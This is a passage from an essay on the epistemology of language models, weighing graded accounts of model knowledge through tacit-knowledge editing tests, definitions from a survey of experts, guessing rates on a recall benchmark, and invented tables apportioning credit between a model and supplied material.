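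Daniel Dennett worried less about drawing such lines. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he recommended the word "sorta" for states that have some features of a full-blown belief. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" sorta knows what she is saying. She can repeat it and perhaps infer that he helps sick people, but she may not know that doctors need qualifications. There is no moment when sorta knowledge becomes real knowledge, just as there was no first mammal.

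Unlike Hetherington, Dennett leaves room for something below knowledge, and the model that succeeds seven times in ten seems to belong there. But "sorta knows" is only useful if we also list what the child or the model can and can't do. The phrase covers a model that fails three times in ten, one that needs a hint and one that can't answer follow-up questions, and these need quite different tests.

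### Prediction as an instrument

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) say language models have their own kind of knowledge, which they call instrumental knowledge. It consists of abilities. A model that has learned to predict words can use prediction as an instrument for other tasks, such as answering questions or summarising a report. They contrast this with people's worldly knowledge, which draws on a structured picture of how things are. They think models could also acquire some degree of worldly knowledge if their grasp of a task comes to reflect the causes and objects behind it.

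Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject this. They point out that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use such things, but the things themselves don't have it. They think Yildirim and Paul mistake a model, in the ordinary scientific sense, for an agent, and assume that being able to predict could amount to understanding causes.

The comparison with a map is a weaker objection to the modest half of the proposal, which concerns instrumental knowledge. If instrumental knowledge is just a set of abilities, a model clearly has some of it, and the only remaining dispute is whether to call it "knowledge". The comparison is a stronger objection to worldly knowledge, because a map can be extremely accurate without knowing anything. Better predictions alone wouldn't move a model along the scale towards knowing things as people do. To judge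 whether it had moved, we would need to look at how it produces its predictions.

### One cause or many memorised sentences

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, does consider a model's internal structure. The paper uses the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which falls between merely behaving as a rule describes and having the rule written down somewhere inside. On this account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a structure inside it produces the behaviour the rule describes, even though nobody can read the rule off that structure.

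A small network that completes sentences about sights in Paris and Berlin might give "Paris" for "The Eiffel Tower is in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and several other sentences about the tower. It might process all these sentences through one shared internal cause, or it might have memorised the answer to each one separately. The outputs would be the same, but only the network with the shared cause would have tacit knowledge that the tower is in Paris.

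A tester can tell a shared cause from memorised pairs by interfering with the network. Changing the shared cause changes the answers to all the sentences about the tower, whereas changing one memorised pair affects only that sentence. Budding's main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who found where a language model seemed to store a fact and edited the weights there. After they changed the tower's location to Berlin, the model also gave the new location when the prompt was reworded, and its output placed the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower.

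Davies thought neural networks couldn't have tacit knowledge. A network represents "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no common feature that makes it process both phrases the same way. Budding replies that the representations don't have to be identical. Modern language models give words with similar meanings similar representations, and this may be enough for the models to process them the same way. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense.

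Budding doesn't present tacit knowledge as a matter of degree, but the editing test suggests a way to grade it. A tester could edit the weights where a model seems to store the fact about Tommy Morgan and count how many differently worded questions get a new answer. If nine in ten do, a single cause produces most of the answers, but if only one does, the model has probably memorised a sentence. Unlike a success rate, this number also gives some evidence of where the fact is, because editing the weights shouldn't much affect an answer that the model is copying from a page.

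### A platypus and 105 experts

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared five philosophical definitions of knowledge and worked out how to test each on a language model. To illustrate the differences, they considered whether Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, knows that platypuses are mammals. Its outputs included the claims that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't.

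On the strictest definition, a model knows a fact only if it also accepts everything that follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. Llama didn't know that platypuses are mammals by this standard. On a more practical definition, a model knows a fact if believing it usually leads to correct answers on related matters, and Llama met this standard. Llama also knew the fact if knowledge requires a justification, because it could list the features that make a platypus a mammal. The definitions disagree even though nobody disputes the model's answers, so a single degree of knowledge would have to combine several scales.

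Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The rest of the answers were undecided or unclear:

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The groups were small and were judging the models of 2024, but their preferences among definitions may outlast those judgments. A majority of both groups (62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists) agreed that knowledge has to come from intellectual virtue, which for a model would mean reaching the answer because it aims at the truth. This definition is close to the view that a knower must deserve credit for being right, and it is one of the hardest to test. Most tests of what models know only check whether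 the answer is right, and philosophers tended to reject the definitions closest to that standard.

### Do models know what they know?

Goldstein's examinee knows a date without knowing that she knows it. Models can have the opposite problem and answer confidently when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with its recall test, AA-Omniscience. The test calculates how often a model guessed instead of declining on the questions it failed to answer correctly.

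In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of these questions at maximum effort. In late October the figure was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that fully knew the limits of its knowledge and wanted to avoid errors would never guess. The two Gemini models are close to that standard, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are far from it.

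A low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Carbon doesn't decline every question. It scored 54 on the full test, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. If that score comes from the same run, Carbon got about 59 of every 100 questions right, got four or five wrong and declined the rest.

A high rate doesn't prove that a model is unaware of its limits either. In an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, a sensible student who knows they don't know the answer will still guess. Training may have taught some models to do the same. A tester could check for this by changing the stated penalty. If Astra declined far more often when told it would lose ten points for a wrong answer, and mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, it knew more about its limits than the 59% suggests.

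The rate also doesn't show whether the examinee knows what it knows. Argon might have correctly answered some of the questions it declined. Forcing it to answer them would show how often it knows something without knowing that it does. On Goldstein's account, a tester could stop there, because anything that knows that it knows also knows that it knows that it knows, and so on. On the fixed-margin view, there are more levels to test, but it is hard to imagine how to test the fifth.

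### What a degree leaves out

Scores on all these scales depend on how the tester words the question. Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a longer version of the same sentence with Hamburg. Suppose one model gets the harmonica question right 70% of the time with every wording, while another always gets it right with seven of ten wordings and never with the other three. Both average 70%, but the second model may well have memorised particular sentences, and a tester could give it any score from 0 to 100% by choosing the wordings. Measuring a degree of knowledge therefore requires a fair sample of questions, and for most facts nobody has decided what a fair sample would be.

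The levels of knowing are also harder to apply to models. The examinee's memory and her doubts about it belong to one person, and her doubts are fairly stable. A model's answer and its stated confidence are separate outputs, and changing the prompt can alter one without the other. The harness could even do the monitoring, using a separate program to estimate how likely each answer is to be right and replace the doubtful ones with "I don't know". Users would see a system that knows its limits, but the fact would be in the model's weights and the knowledge of how far to trust it would be in the separate program.

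Most importantly for the question of whose answer it is, a degree of knowledge can be high because of the material a model was given. A model given a good article on the Berlin Wall will answer nearly every follow-up question about how the Wall came to open. By Hetherington's measure, something here knows the fact very well, but the measure counts aspects of the fact the same way whether they come from the model's weights or from the article. Success rates have the same limitation, as do Wei's levels if the article also contains the explanations.

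### Owning an answer to a degree

The gradualist's best reply is that ownership also comes in degrees. Philosophers already allow a hearer to share credit for a true belief with the person who told them. If a model can share credit with an article in the same way, we don't need to find the exact point at which the answer becomes the model's own.

Salow's discussion of what better knowledge might be, if it isn't more levels, suggests how to make this precise. One option is to ask how much of a success is due to the knower's own capacities, and to measure that by how much worse the conditions would have to get before those capacities failed. For a model, worse conditions would include less help and misleading help. Here are invented results for two models on the harmonica question:

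| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Page with the right answer | 100% | 100% |
| Hint that the first name is Tommy | 90% | 100% |
| No help | 70% | 0% |
| No help, question reworded | 65% | 0% |
| Page with a wrong answer | 50% | 0% |

Both models are always right when they have the page, so testing them only with the page would not show a difference. Model A's success declines gradually as conditions get worse, while Model B fails as soon as the hint is removed. The answer therefore seems to be mostly A's own and only slightly B's, and we can say this without choosing a cut-off.

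Turning the table into a single number is harder, because the result depends on which conditions the tester includes and how much each one counts. The average is 75% for A and 40% for B, but B's would drop to 25% if the tester left out the page with the right answer. The tests behind the numbers also have limits. Removing or replacing a document can't always show which source a model used when it had two, and when a score depends on how well a model and a harness suit each other, part of it can't be attributed to either alone.

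We might measure the help itself instead. Suppose there are eight harmonica players who could have been on the recording, and two are called Tommy. Picking one out of eight takes three yes-or-no questions, and picking one out of two takes a single question:

hint's share = (log₂ 8 − log₂ 2) / log₂ 8 = 2/3

The hint supplied two thirds of the information needed to find the name, and the model supplied the rest. These shares depend on there being eight candidates. If the model had to find the name among a million people, of whom one in a thousand is called Tommy, the hint's share would be only half. The relevant list is presumably the one the model was choosing from, which we could estimate roughly from the probability it gave each name before the hint.

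All of this is possible, but it takes a lot of work. With five conditions, ten wordings and twenty tries for each combination, a tester would need a thousand runs to estimate how far one model owns one fact. Hardly anyone would do that for a fact about a harmonica, but it might be worth the effort for a drug dose or a step in making a weapon.
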